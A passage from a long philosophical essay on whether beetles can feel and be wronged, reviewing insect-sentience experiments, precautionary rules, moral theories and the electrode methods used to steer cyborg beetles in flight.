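Next, in a separate dish, the researchers fed apple to one group of larvae and wheat bran to the other, then put a drop of lemon juice on each larva's mouth. They repeated this until the larva backed into its paper holder and stayed there for three minutes, which usually took two rounds in all. Then they returned all twenty larvae to the maze, this time without any reward.

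On the first trial, all of the larvae that had eaten bran with lemon went to the old apple branch, and none of those that had eaten apple with lemon did. Over all five trials, the averages were 58% for the first group and 14.5% for the second. The first group gradually stopped going to the branch, as one would expect once it no longer led to apple.

Nothing unpleasant had ever happened to a larva in that branch. To avoid it, a larva seems to have had to combine two things it had learned in different places: that the branch leads to apple, and that apple now comes with lemon. People often do the same. Someone who falls ill after eating oysters at a friend's house may well avoid the oyster bar the next day, even though they have never fallen ill there.

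The comparison group makes the result much more convincing, because those larvae had also tasted lemon and it alone did not stop them exploring. In a pilot experiment, Dissegna and colleagues also found that larvae put off one food would still eat another, which is evidence against a general loss of appetite.

The 0% figure is slightly less dramatic than it sounds, though, because the researchers scored a trial as zero if the larva took the other branch or failed to reach the end of either branch within five minutes. Some of the ten may have stayed put. If the branch still smelled faintly of apple, a larva that had come to dislike apple could also have turned back without remembering where the branch led. Two groups of ten from a single laboratory are limited evidence that mealworms have an ability which, according to Dissegna and colleagues, nobody had yet demonstrated in any invertebrate.

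If the result holds up, it would be good evidence that a mealworm can have a goal and drop it when the goal loses its value. It would also count against one of the explanations without feeling that Brown and Birch offered for trade-offs in bees, which is that the animal acts from habit, because habit would have taken the mealworms straight back to the apple branch. It would not show whether the lemon felt bad to the mealworms, because an animal could register apple as something to avoid, and act on that, without feeling anything. Dissegna and colleagues write of a "complex and rich mind", but a maze experiment with twenty larvae is not enough to establish one.

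The experiment may not even add a third point to beetles' score, because the criterion for learning concerns harmful stimuli, and lemon juice is unpleasant but not clearly harmful. The subjects were also larvae, which the reviewers score separately from adults.

### Studies from 2026

More recent work on beetles has added little about pain. Bylewska, Gmyrek and colleagues (2026), in *A possible role of Painless channel in the regulation of immune system*, studied a gene called *Painless* in mealworm beetles. The gene codes for a channel in the cell membrane that helps insects detect harmful heat, among other things. It was active in the brain and nerve cord, which fits with the point already credited to beetles for nociceptors. But the study was about immunity, and the gene was also active in blood cells and fatty tissue. Despite the gene's name, its activity is little evidence about pain.

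Another study, *Predator avoidance behaviour in green tortoise beetles depends on environment*, tested how wild beetles defend themselves. The researchers poked each beetle on the back of its shield with a wooden stick, up to three times. Some beetles dropped off the leaf, others pulled in their legs and antennae and held on, and in 138 of 1,534 observations the beetle walked away. Beetles clearly have more than one response to a threat. But the researchers designed the poke to imitate a predator's touch without injuring the beetles, and nothing the beetles did amounts to tending a wound.

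The most important studies have not yet been done. In *Towards Bioethical and Functional Standards in the Slaughter Methods of Edible Insects*, Sánchez-Velázquez and Hernández-Álvarez (2026) describe the data on mealworms and other farmed insects as limited and name beetles among the groups that need more research. Researchers could presumably repeat the soldering-iron experiments on adult beetles without much difficulty, and we would learn more about beetles from one good study of that kind than from ten more on bees.

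### From flies and bees to beetles

In the meantime, a judge has to decide how far findings about other insects apply to beetles. This matters because beetles score two when assessed on their own, but insects as a class score seven when reviewers pool the evidence.

The case for pooling starts from shared ancestry. Fischer and colleagues give the example of fleas, which are among the closest living relatives of flies. Nobody has produced the relevant data on nociceptors in fleas, so under the present rules reviewers would have to record very low confidence. Yet it would be odd to treat fleas as a complete mystery, because the genes behind nociception are so old that humans and fruit flies share versions of some of them, and no insect studied so far lacks them altogether. Researchers have used the same kind of evidence to correct the old belief that a male mantis goes on mating while a female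 eats him because he cannot detect the damage. According to Rethink Priorities' *The evolution of nociception in arthropods*, mantises have six of the seven known categories of nociception genes, so that explanation is probably wrong.

This kind of reasoning can go further with beetles. The insect family tree has a major division between insects that pass through a pupal stage, such as flies and beetles, and insects that do not, such as cockroaches. If flies and cockroaches share a feature, a likely explanation is that they inherited it from a common ancestor, which was also an ancestor of beetles. Beetles should then have the feature too, unless they have lost it or flies and cockroaches evolved it separately.

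Flies and cockroaches both meet five of the criteria: the four neural ones and learning. Applying the argument to all five would raise beetles' score from two to five, the threshold for "strong evidence", without any new research on beetles.

But a point requires high confidence, and an inference from distant relatives may not provide it. Some traits are also easily gained and lost. Fischer and colleagues point to a single subfamily of bees in which living in colonies with a queen and workers evolved three separate times, and as many as twelve lineages went back to living alone. Somebody who inferred from a few species that all these bees live in colonies would be wrong about many of them. Behaviour may be especially hard to infer, since an animal's way of life shapes it. A bumblebee has to compare flowers all day and remember which were worth visiting, while a beetle that lives in a sack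 of grain may never face a choice of that kind.

Fischer and colleagues also say that governments often apply the framework to a whole class because this follows precedent and keeps legislation consistent and simple. Those are good reasons to draft a law that way, but they aren't evidence about beetles.

It seems sensible to infer beetles' nerves and body chemistry from those of related insects, but to ask for direct tests of their behaviour. Barrett is willing to bet that further research would find the link between nociceptors and the brain in other adult insects, because it has already been found on both sides of the family tree. On this approach beetles would probably meet three or four criteria, about as many as bees did in 2022, which is still below the threshold but much more than no evidence.

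Larvae raise the same problem within a single species. A young cockroach is roughly a small adult, but a mealworm rebuilds most of its body in the pupa. The reviewers assessed juveniles separately and found even larger gaps in the research on them. Faunalytics' *Sentience Of Adult Versus Juvenile Insects* describes an attempt to estimate how much adults and juveniles differ, partly so that advocates can decide which to help first.

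The best experiment on beetle behaviour used larvae, but engineers steer adults. Older studies that Dissegna and colleagues cite found that mealworm beetles remember as adults what they learned as larvae, so at least part of what the larva's nervous system stores must survive into adulthood. That makes it reasonable to expect adult darkling beetles to have goals too, and more reasonable than expecting it from experiments with bees. But nobody has given adult beetles the lemon test, and until somebody does, we should judge larvae and adults separately.

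### A deeper doubt

Even a perfect set of experiments might not settle whether beetles have experiences. Cartmill (2020), in *Do beetles have experiences?*, argues that people believe in one another's consciousness for three reasons: other people have similar bodies, behave in similar ways, and describe similar experiences. Neither dogs nor beetles can describe their experiences. Beetle brains also evolved separately from ours, which leaves only analogies between beetles and us.

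Cartmill, a biological anthropologist, distrusts those analogies. A sleepwalker can drive a car, so a human brain can produce complicated behaviour without awareness. What he calls the Darwinist's Dilemma is that we can infer pain from a kicked dog's yelp only if the yelp is useless. If it is useful, for instance as a warning to the dog's relatives, natural selection could have produced it whether or not the dog feels anything. The same applies to a bee that becomes cautious after being shaken, since caution is useful in a dangerous place, and presumably to a mealworm that avoids lemon.

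The dilemma proves too much, because it applies equally to a human scream, which is also useful. A behaviour can be both useful and accompanied by feeling. If pain evolved because it makes animals protect themselves, we should expect an animal in pain to protect itself in useful ways. Cartmill does show that we cannot use the usefulness of a behaviour to distinguish animals that feel from those that do not.

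His more important point is that no theory of what causes consciousness is good enough for us to infer it from the arrangement of a nervous system. Fischer, writing in Asterisk, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from much the same ignorance. He argues that we know of no trait that pain requires and insects lack, so the simplest assumption is that their responses to harm come with pain. That seems too generous, because a detached cockroach leg, for example, also responds to harm, and almost nobody thinks it feels anything. Neither argument gives a good reason to be confident about beetles.

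Cartmill concludes that until there is such a theory, decisions about the moral status of invertebrates will depend on individual intuitions about what is "a safe bet". He is right that we are deciding under uncertainty, but people who disagree about the probabilities can still agree on rules for making these decisions, and they can do so before they know which animals the rules will favour.

### Three rules for acting in doubt

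Caution must have some limit. *Edible insects* points out that a rule protecting everything not proven to lack feeling would also cover inanimate objects, because some philosophers hold that all matter has a trace of experience.

One way to set the limit is with a threshold, as the eight-criteria framework does. Under this rule, an animal is owed precautions if it meets five of the criteria, and none otherwise. Applied strictly, the rule leaves beetles out. Anyone can check the result, which is the rule's great advantage, but it can't distinguish an animal that has failed the tests from one that nobody has tested, so an industry that used beetles would have a reason to hope that nobody studied them.

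Fischer and colleagues defend the threshold of five criteria as a reasonable basis for precautions such as legal protection. They add that the evidence required should depend on how burdensome the precaution is. Very little evidence should be enough when the burden is almost nothing. The two criteria beetles meet may therefore be enough to justify a few minutes of anaesthetic, even if they are too few to justify new legislation.

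Jonathan Birch builds an approach around this idea in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024). He first asks whether there is a realistic possibility that an animal is sentient, based on evidence and not just on imagination. If there is, he then asks which precautions are proportionate to the risk. A proportionate precaution must be permissible in principle, adequate to reduce the risk, no more burdensome than necessary, and consistent with how we treat similar risks. Birch would put these questions to panels of ordinary citizens, because the answers depend on values as well as science.

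Beetles should be given anaesthetic before an operation to implant electrodes, because it is cheap, it wrongs nobody, and we would insist on it for a mouse. It is less certain that the anaesthetic is adequate. *Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects’ welfare?* (Crump, Gibbons and colleagues, 2023) warns that painkilling drugs also affect how insects move and learn, which makes it hard to tell whether a calmer insect is hurting less. The paper still recommends anaesthetics or painkillers for invasive procedures, along with using fewer insects and replacing live ones where an alternative would work as well. A complete ban on steering beetles would be much harder to justify as proportionate, at least where the beetles might find someone under a collapsed building.

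Proportionality suits the evidence on beetles better than a fixed threshold does, but it doesn't produce an answer by itself. Two reasonable people could agree on every fact about beetles and still disagree about whether a precaution is excessive, and no formula can settle their disagreement.

The third rule does offer a formula, which Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, set out in *The Moral Problem of Other Minds* (2018). We multiply the probability that a being is sentient by the moral weight it would have if it were, and give it that much weight in our decisions. There is no cut-off, so an animal with a one in ten chance of being sentient gets a tenth of the consideration it would get if we were certain.

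Applying this rule requires an estimate of how much is at stake for an animal that does feel. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has tried to estimate this as a welfare range, which is the difference between the best and worst an animal can feel at any given time, relative to the same difference for a human. Its researchers cannot measure this directly, so they infer it from behavioural and physical traits. Their 2023 estimates already allow for the chance that the animal feels nothing. The central figures were about 7% of the human range for honeybees, 1.3% for black soldier flies and 0.2% for silkworms, with lower bounds of zero for all three. The estimates did not cover beetles.

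### A sum for one hundred beetles

Suppose that an engineer uses 100 beetles, and that each one spends an hour feeling as bad as a beetle can feel. This is deliberately the worst case, and a beetle under anaesthetic should be nowhere near it. We can then ask how many hours of the worst human suffering this would equal. The calculation is:

expected suffering = number of beetles × probability that they feel × how bad a beetle's worst hour is compared with a person's × hours

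Nobody knows the middle two numbers, so the figures here are illustrative. In the low case, the probability that beetles feel is 1%, and a beetle's worst hour would be a thousandth as bad as a person's. In the high case, the figures are 50% and a fifth. The probabilities are not unreasonable. According to a comment under Barrett and colleagues' summary, the researcher Luke Muehlhauser gave probabilities of 10% and 25% that fruit flies are conscious, both of which fall between 1% and 50%.

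| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Beetles | 100 | 100 |
| Probability that they feel | 1% | 50% |
| A beetle's worst hour compared with a person's | 0.1% | 20% |
| Hours for each beetle | 1 | 1 |
| Equivalent in the worst human suffering | 3.6 seconds | 10 hours |

The high answer is 10,000 times the low one. Rethink Priorities' central figures for other insects give a narrower range: 12 minutes if beetles are like silkworms, 78 minutes if they are like black soldier flies, and about seven hours if they are like honeybees. So the result depends mostly on which insect one thinks a beetle resembles, and the evidence does not settle that.

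A calculation this unstable can still help with some decisions. If welfare were all that mattered, saving someone's life would justify even ten hours of terrible suffering, so a person who is sure that the beetles will save a life does not need to know which column is right. Someone planning a demonstration at a trade fair does need to know, because three and a half seconds of suffering would hardly count against the demonstration, while ten hours would be an excellent reason to cancel it.

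The calculation above doesn't include the beetle's lifespan, because an hour of pain lasts an hour however long the animal has left to live. As Faunalytics explains, lifespan does affect an animal's total capacity for welfare, which is its welfare range multiplied by its lifespan. A beetle that lives for three months therefore has far less welfare to gain or lose overall than a tortoise with the same range.

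The sum measures how much welfare is at stake, not whether anyone is wronged. Using 100 beetles instead of one makes the total a hundred times larger, but it gives no single beetle a stronger complaint. Someone can also be wronged when the total is zero. The uninvited neighbour in the armchair, for example, wronged the woman without reducing her welfare. If a beetle has a claim not to be controlled, or a claim that nobody should gamble with its pain, the sum will not show it, because the calculation leaves out what people owe the beetle.

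## Which beings can be wronged

Even if beetles can feel, and some of what they feel is bad, it doesn't follow that anyone can wrong a beetle. Its pain might be bad only in the way a drought is, without wronging anyone.

Some philosophers think that any being that can feel can be wronged. Jones (2022), in *Moral Status*, holds that any being whose experiences matter to it has interests, and that we can wrong a being with interests by harming it without justification. On this view, a beetle that feels can be wronged. Other philosophers require something more than feeling, but disagree about what.

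### Doing wrong and wronging someone

In *What is it to Wrong Someone?*, the philosopher Michael Thompson distinguishes "He did wrong", which is about one person, from "He wronged her", which connects two people, one of whom owed something to the other. People often confuse these judgements, and in many cases both are true. To take the example in *Why Obligations Can't Be Bipolar (Directed) All the Way Down*, someone who breaks a promise does wrong and also wrongs the person they made it to.

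You can act wrongly without wronging anyone. Suppose a stranger pries into matters that are none of his business, and you lie to him. Thompson thinks you may have reason to be ashamed of the lie, but you have not wronged the stranger, who was "the occasion, not the victim" of your lapse.

The law draws a similar line between lawsuits and criminal trials. In a lawsuit, one party complains that the other has wronged her, and the court may order the other to make amends to her. In a criminal trial, the verdict is about the defendant alone, and Thompson observes that a rare bird or an old building could take the victim's place. A criminal law against cruelty to beetles could therefore protect them well without implying that anyone owes them anything.

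One way to tell whether an act wrongs an animal or only reduces total welfare is to ask whether helping another animal could make up for it. Suppose an engineer hurts one beetle and then gives another extra sugar jelly. Total beetle welfare may be unchanged. But if the engineer owed it to the first beetle not to hurt it, feeding the second doesn't make up for the harm.

Thompson considers three accounts of what connects agents who can wrong each other. They might share a social practice of justice, as Hume thought, a human form of life, as Aristotle thought, or the capacity to reason and act on principle, as Kant thought. Beetles and dogs meet none of these conditions, but most people believe that someone who tortures a dog wrongs the dog. Thompson hardly discusses animals and finds serious problems with all three accounts, so his paper is more useful for understanding what wronging is than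 for deciding which beings we can wrong.

Theories of rights offer two other answers. According to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, you owe a duty to the person who has the power to release you from it, as a lender can cancel a debt. A beetle can't release anyone from a duty, so on this theory it has no rights. Neither does a newborn baby, which is a common objection to the theory. According to Joseph Raz, a being has a right when its interest is enough reason to place someone else under a duty. A beetle could more easily have rights on this theory, but Raz adds that the being must be capable of having rights, and whether a beetle is capable of having them is disputed.

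### Cruelty without a victim

People who deny that animals have claims rarely think we may treat them however we like. Kant held that cruelty to animals damages the cruel person's character and so breaches a duty we have to ourselves. *A direct Kantian duty to animals* points out the odd implication that when we mistreat an animal, we wrong ourselves, not the animal.

Peter Carruthers, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, gives a similar explanation of a case involving insects in *Invertebrate Minds* (2007). A little boy spends an afternoon pulling the legs off ants for fun. Most people would tell him off, but Carruthers thinks they can do so without believing that the ants suffer or that their suffering matters. The boy believes he is making the ants suffer and enjoys it, and a child who does this is likely to develop a bad character.

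On this explanation, what the ants feel makes no difference. The boy would deserve the same telling-off if the ants were convincing toys that he thought were alive. An engineer who steered a beetle with real regret, to find survivors under rubble, would show no cruelty even if the beetle were in agony. This seems to leave out the main thing. Most of us would think the beetle's agony was a large part of what was wrong, however good the engineer's character.

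Robert Nozick raised another difficulty in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If hurting animals isn't wrong in itself, he asked, why would it corrupt a person who keeps the difference between animals and people firmly in mind? Someone who enjoys hitting a baseball with a bat isn't noticeably more likely to hit someone's head. Hurting an animal seems to reveal a bad character because the animal's pain already matters.

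*A Critique of the Kantian Theory of Indirect Duties to Animals* (2014) argues that Kant's view has trouble explaining how people matter, too. Kant tells us to respect the humanity in a person, by which he means their rational nature. If only rational nature matters for its own sake, then human beings matter only indirectly, because they have it. But a human toothache seems to matter directly, even though it is not a fault in anyone's reasoning.

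An engineer who enjoyed making beetles struggle would have the vice of cruelty, but that cannot settle whether a beetle can be wronged.

### Theories that count a beetle's suffering

Utilitarians judge an act by how much it adds to or takes from the welfare of everyone affected. Peter Singer, whose *Animal Liberation* (1975) made this approach influential in animal ethics, argues that similar interests deserve equal consideration whatever the species, so a pain of a given strength and length is equally bad in a beetle and a person. In practice he has been cautious about insects, writing in *Are Insects Conscious?* (2016) that we should first finish extending serious consideration to vertebrates, whose capacity to suffer is much less doubtful.

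If a beetle feels, a utilitarian must count its suffering, but being wronged is not a basic idea in utilitarianism. Suppose that steering a beetle causes it some pain and spares a trapped person much more. A utilitarian concludes that the engineer should steer the beetle and that the beetle has no grounds for complaint. If the pain outweighs the benefit, steering is wrong because it makes the world worse, as wasting medicine does. A utilitarian may still find it useful to talk of rights, because people who respect rights tend to do more good, but those rights are a means to welfare.

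Many people find this unacceptable for humans but quite reasonable for animals. Nozick discussed this position, which he called "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". It says that we may use an animal whenever the benefits to others are greater than its loss, but may not use a person in this way without their consent. A defender of cyborg beetles might well accept this position, since it allows beetles to be used in a rescue while still counting their pain.

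Nozick himself doubted that utilitarianism was a complete moral theory even for animals. The position also needs a reason for drawing a sharp line between animals and people. One possible reason is that people can plan their lives and reflect on what they do, but some humans lack these abilities, and some animals have more of them than others.

### Theories that give animals claims

Tom Regan, in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), rejected the idea that we may weigh one individual's losses against another's gains. He argued that every "subject of a life" has inherent value, so nobody may treat it merely as a resource. A subject of a life has beliefs and desires, perception and memory, and a sense of the future, including its own. It has an emotional life, can act to get what it wants, and remains the same individual over time. Its life goes well or badly for it, regardless of its usefulness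 to anyone else.

A beetle may meet part of this description. Beetles perceive and remember, and the mealworms that abandoned the apple branch seemed to be pursuing a goal. But there is no evidence that a beetle has a sense of its own future, and little evidence that it has an emotional life. Regan was thinking mainly of mammals, and a beetle probably does not meet his standard.

A beetle that doesn't meet Regan's standard could still have rights, because he offered the standard as sufficient for having them and left open whether it was necessary. He also thought that inherent value does not come in degrees, so if a beetle had any, it would have as much as a person. That gives people who accept his theory a strong reason to be careful about who qualifies.

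In *Fellow Creatures* (2018), Christine Korsgaard starts from Kant's ethics but rejects his conclusion about animals. She argues that when I pursue my own comfort or safety, I treat it as worth pursuing and expect others to respect it. Much of what I want, such as food and freedom from pain, is good for me because I am a creature whose life can go well or badly from its own point of view, not because I am rational. Consistency then requires me to treat the good of other such creatures as worth respecting too. Animals cannot take part in making moral laws, but the laws we make can still protect them.

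Korsgaard holds, then, that we have duties to any animal with a good of its own. She also holds that things are always good or bad for someone, and she objects to utilitarians who treat animals as containers for pleasure and pain. If a beetle feels, it seems to have the kind of good that her argument requires. The weak point is the step from my own case to the beetle's. I can demand respect for my good and give reasons for the demand. A critic may say that other people have duties to me because I can do this, and that a creature unable to make demands is different. Korsgaard can reply that we don't think a baby's pain matters less because the baby can't make or defend such a demand.

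Shelly Kagan, in *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019), thinks that moral status comes in degrees, which depend on how developed a being's mental capacities are. He rejects both equal status and a sharp line at humanity. On his view, the same amount of pain counts for less in a being of lower status, and rights also vary in strength. It might take saving a thousand lives to justify killing one innocent person, and far less to justify killing a mouse. A beetle that feels could have a claim, but one that is easily overridden.

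Kagan's theory matches what most people already think, which makes it attractive but also gives us reason to be suspicious of it. Because it ranks beings by mental capacity, it seems to place some human beings below others, and Kagan has to work hard to soften that result. But he doesn't have to explain, as defenders of Nozick's formula do, why rights should vanish all at once somewhere between a person and a beetle.

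### Insects with desires and no claims

Carruthers's position is unusual because he has a high opinion of insect minds but thinks we owe them nothing. He argues first that what matters about pain is that a creature wants it to stop and does not get what it wants, rather than how the pain feels. Some patients given morphine report that the pain feels the same but that they no longer mind it, and we stop feeling sorry for them. On this view, the moral question is whether an insect has desires that can be frustrated.

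He thinks many insects do, and one of his examples comes from honeybees. Researchers trained some bees to visit a feeder on a boat in the middle of a lake and others to visit one on the shore, and then made the sugar much stronger at both. Both groups danced in the hive to tell other bees where the food was. Many bees flew to the shore, but none flew out over the lake. When the researchers moved the boat closer to the far shore, more bees flew to it. The bees seem to have compared the message with what they knew of the area, which is hard to explain as a reflex.

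So it is possible to sympathise with a bee. Carruthers points out that we are not always required to sympathise where we can. In his example, a man whose family was murdered in front of him later finds the killer sinking in quicksand, and nobody would criticise him for feeling no sympathy. Carruthers accepts that the killer, unlike the bee, has done something to lose our sympathy. He replies that being an insect might also remove the requirement, since nobody has shown otherwise.

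At this point he relies on a conviction. It is "a fixed point" for him that invertebrates have no direct claims on us, and he regards the opposite belief as "a serious moral perversion". He sets out four beliefs that are hard to hold together:

1. When people suffer, our main reason for concern is that their desires are frustrated.
2. Some invertebrates also have desires that can be frustrated.
3. The suffering of invertebrates makes no direct claim on us.
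4. The suffering of some other animals, such as dogs and horses, does.

Carruthers gives up the fourth belief, or keeps only a very weak version of it. He prefers contractualism, the view that morality is roughly a set of rules that rational agents could agree to live by. Babies, like insects, can't agree to rules, but he argues that a society would not be stable unless it gave all human beings the same basic standing, a reason that doesn't extend to insects.

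Mikhalevich and Powell (2020), in *Minds without spines*, reply that he assumes what he needs to prove. If a well-supported theory of moral standing implies that some insects matter, we could give up either the theory or the conviction that they don't. They also give reasons to distrust the conviction. People tend to feel less empathy for animals that look unfamiliar and are less willing to credit disgusting animals with minds, and many insects are both. Fischer, writing in Asterisk, admits that he would find it very hard to deny that ants are sentient if they were as big and rare as rhinos.

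This bias makes the strength of the conviction poor evidence, though Carruthers could still be right, since a bias can lead to a true belief. His argument also implies that a person can't wrong a dog, which many defenders of cyborg beetles won't want to accept. Anyone who thinks a person can wrong a dog still holds the fourth belief and needs another reason to exclude the beetle.

### Weak claims for insects

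Carruthers fears that if insects had claims, we would have to sweep the ground in front of us as we walked. The entomologist Jeffrey Lockwood had already proposed a much less demanding rule in *The Moral Standing of Insects and the Ethics of Extinction* (1987). He argued that we should not do things we can reasonably expect to kill insects or cause them more than trivial pain, if we can avoid doing them with little or no loss to ourselves. Lockwood bases the rule on sentience, so it protects individual insects and gives species no special status.

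In *Not to Harm a Fly: Our Ethical Obligations to Insects* (1988), Lockwood argued that insects that can feel pain have an interest in avoiding it. His rule would place few demands on an engineer. It would require anaesthetic before surgery and allow a rescue that needed a live beetle, though it might well forbid operating on a beetle for a party trick. But it covers only pain and death, so an engineer could follow it fully and still control a beetle all day.

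Mikhalevich and Powell also separate moral standing from equal treatment. An animal's interests may limit what we can do to it even if it has no absolute right. They compare conflicts between our interests and an insect's to the choices people already make between humans and mice. This answers much of Carruthers's worry, because we can take account of an ant and still decide to walk to work. But they also think we owe sentient animals conditions in which they can flourish and develop their natural abilities, which is much more than sparing them pain.

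Several philosophers replied to the paper. In *Problems with basing insect ethics on individuals' welfare*, Monsó and Osuna-Mascaró (2020) say that our dealings with insects often involve far more individuals than moral theories allow for, and that it can be unclear what counts as one individual. A bee is in some ways part of a colony, and a caterpillar's body breaks down almost entirely before it becomes a butterfly. Since we can only wrong particular individuals, this is a real difficulty for a theory of claims, but a small one for a cyborg beetle, which is a single adult with its own backpack.

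Jones and a co-author mostly agree with Mikhalevich and Powell but ask how to measure an insect's welfare when its interests conflict with ours. A weak claim is of limited use if nobody can tell when something outweighs it. Lockwood's rule partly avoids this problem because it depends mainly on the burden on us, which is much easier to estimate.

Two other replies would lower the bar further. Delon et al. (2020) argue that an insect's agency might give it interests even if it feels nothing. An ant, for example, can recognise and avoid something that once injured it. Roger Crisp, in *Invertebrate Ethics*, also thinks that a life without feeling may contain some welfare. He adds that justice favours giving priority to invertebrates, because their lives are worth much less to them than most vertebrates' lives are to those vertebrates. This reverses the thought behind "just beetles" by treating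 having little as a reason for more concern. The comparison with poverty is doubtful, though, since we give priority to poor people partly because they could have had more, and a beetle could never have had the life of a dog.

The dispute continued in June 2026, in replies to a paper by Jonathan Birch. O'Brien (2026), in *Ethics for a tragic world*, calls the problem "the insect challenge". If insects are sentient, and sentience is enough for a strong right not to be harmed, then much of ordinary life is seriously wrong, because it harms insects on a vast scale. Birch draws on Gandhi to argue that insects deserve direct concern but have no right against harm necessary for health or farming. Pepper (2026), in *In Defence of Robust Rights for All Sentient Creatures*, defends the strong right not to be harmed.

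Birch's view is easier to accept, but it depends heavily on what counts as "necessary". A team that could find survivors just as quickly with a small robot could not claim to need the beetles. If Pepper is right, even a real need may not justify using them.

### A claim against pain alone

A defender of cyborg beetles might accept that a beetle has a claim not to be hurt but deny that it has any claim to freedom or to life. This view would allow painless control. It need not be special pleading, since humans can also have one claim without another. A four-year-old, for example, has a strong claim not to be beaten but almost none to choose her own bedtime.

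If claims rest on interests, as Raz thinks, each claim needs its own interest. An animal that can feel pain has an interest in avoiding it, but an interest in staying alive may require more. Mikhalevich and Powell note that a painless death harms a person partly because it defeats their hopes for the future, and that an animal with no such hopes may lose nothing by dying. The usual objection is that death also deprives an animal of pleasures it would have had, whether or not it was looking forward to them. If a beetle enjoys sugar jelly, for example, death deprives it of that enjoyment. Even so, its interest in living could be much weaker than its interest in avoiding pain.

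Whether a beetle can have a claim to freedom is a harder question than whether it can have a claim against pain, and the answer depends partly on why pain is bad. If pain is bad because of how it feels, a beetle could have a claim against pain and nothing else, and controlling it in a way it couldn't feel would not violate that claim. But if Carruthers is right that pain is bad because it frustrates a desire, then frustrating other desires is bad too, as when a beetle wants to go left and has to go right. Carruthers denies that either frustration gives an insect a claim. But someone who accepts his account of pain and thinks that hurting a beetle wrongs it will find it hard to explain why frustrating its other desires never could.

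Francescotti asks whether the sensation and the frustrated desire might both matter morally, which seems the most plausible view. The patients on morphine still feel something unusual that most of us would rather avoid, and a person who badly wants to leave a room and can't has a complaint even if nothing hurts. If both matter, a being could have a claim against pain alone only if it has no desires that being controlled frustrates. Whether a beetle has such desires while an operator steers it is a factual question about beetles, which moral theory can't answer.

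We may overrule the four-year-old about bedtime because sleep is good for her, but her having little claim to choose doesn't show that we may use her for our own purposes. The example therefore doesn't justify sending a beetle under a collapsed building, since the operator isn't doing it for the beetle.

### Taking chances with a being that may feel

All of this assumes that beetles feel, and an engineer does not know whether they do. A hunter who fires into a bush without checking whether anyone is behind it is in a similar position. If the shot hits a walker, the hunter has wronged her. "I wasn't sure anyone was there" is no defence, because her complaint is that the hunter fired without being sure. If nobody is there, the hunter has still acted recklessly but has not wronged anybody. The hunter's knowledge and actions are the same in both cases, so whether an act has a victim can depend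 on a fact that the person doing it doesn't know.

The same should be true of an engineer who operates on a beetle without anaesthetic. If beetles feel and can have claims, the engineer has wronged the beetle. If they feel nothing, the engineer has wronged no one but still took a risk that was easy to avoid.

The hunter knows that walkers feel pain and doubts only whether one is there, while the engineer can see the beetle and doubts whether it can feel. The engineer's kind of doubt doesn't seem to excuse people either. Into the 1980s, surgeons operated on some newborn babies with little or no anaesthetic, partly because many doctors doubted that newborns felt pain as older patients do. The babies did feel pain, and it is hard to believe that they weren't wronged just because doctors doubted it.

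But ignorance is sometimes a good excuse. The careful driver who had a stroke did not wrong the pedestrian, because nobody could have expected him to prevent it. Recklessness requires a risk that a reasonable person would have avoided, and that depends on how likely the harm is, how bad it would be and how hard it would be to prevent. *Ethical Oversight for Insect Research* (2025) argues that a realistic possibility of sentience is enough to make us responsible for considering an animal's welfare. Lockwood's rule is narrower, because it covers only pain we can reasonably expect to cause. The evidence about beetles is so thin that pain might be a realistic possibility even if we can't reasonably expect it.

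Lockwood had his own anatomy students anaesthetise insects before any experiment they would expect to hurt a mouse. Since the precaution takes so little effort, skipping it is reckless even for someone who thinks beetles probably feel nothing.

The case would be different if the only way to avoid risking harm to the beetle were to give up a rescue. An operator who had used anaesthetic, chosen the weakest signal that worked and sent a beetle to look for a trapped child could reasonably say that the remaining risk was worth taking. If the beetle suffered anyway, the operator would have harmed it, but not recklessly. The beetle might still have some other claim against being used.

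### What each theory implies

The table assumes that beetles feel. If they don't, they could still have interests, but only under the view of Delon and colleagues or Crisp's suggestion about welfare without feeling.

| Theory | What a being needs | Does a beetle plausibly have it? | What follows for the beetle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism (Singer) | The capacity to suffer or enjoy | Yes | Its suffering counts, but it has no basic claims |
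| Utilitarianism for animals, rights for people (discussed by Nozick) | Feeling, to count; being a person, to have rights | Feeling only | People may use it if the benefits exceed its loss |
| Subject of a life (Regan) | Beliefs, desires, emotions and a sense of its own future | Probably not in full | A strong right not to be a mere resource if it qualifies; otherwise left open |
| A good of one's own (Korsgaard) | A life that goes well or badly from its own point of view | Yes | People have duties to it, and its own good decides what they are |
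| Degrees of status (Kagan) | Mental capacities, which raise status as they develop | Yes, to a low degree | Weak claims that give way easily |
| Indirect duties (Kant) | Rational nature | No | No claims, but cruelty to it is a vice |
| Contractualism (Carruthers) | Rational agency, or being human | No | No direct claims, even if it has desires |
| Minimum ethic (Lockwood) | Sentience | Yes | Protection from death and more than trivial pain when this costs people little |
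| Standing without equality (Mikhalevich and Powell) | Sentience | Yes | Its interests limit what people may do, though perhaps not as rights |
| Robust rights (Pepper) | Sentience | Yes | A strong right not to be harmed |
| Agency (Delon et al.) | Flexible action guided by what is good or bad for it | Quite possibly | Moral standing, even without feeling |

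## What remote control does to a beetle, and whether beetles have an interest in freedom

Whether steering frustrates anything a beetle wants depends on what the electrodes do. Some stimulate a muscle directly, while others send a false signal that the beetle reacts to, which leaves much more of the movement to the beetle.

### How an operator flies a beetle

In *Remote radio control of insect flight* (2009), Sato, Berry and colleagues described an early version of the backpack that LaBossiere took as his example. For free flight they used a flower beetle about six centimetres long. They stuck a radio receiver and a battery to its back with beeswax, then ran thin steel wires into its brain, its optic lobes (the parts of the brain that handle signals from the eyes) and a flight muscle on each side. The operator could send the beetle four commands.

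1. To start a flight, the operator sends pulses between the two optic lobes at a rate of a hundred a second. All ten beetles in the tethered tests began beating their wings, typically half a second after the first pulse.
2. To turn the beetle, the operator stimulates the flight muscle on the side away from the turn. Half a second of this swung a beetle round by about 20° or 32°, depending on the side, and about three commands in four worked.
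3. To bring it lower, the operator sends pulses to the brain. One second of them made a beetle drop by about 60 centimetres.
4. To stop the flight, the operator sends a single pulse between the optic lobes. The wings usually stopped within a tenth of a second.

The beetle still does most of the flying. The commands don't drive individual wingbeats, and after the take-off signal the beetles typically flew for another 45 seconds without further stimulation, though one flew for 38 minutes. They also brought themselves level with the ground, which is why an operator can turn a beetle by stimulating just one muscle.

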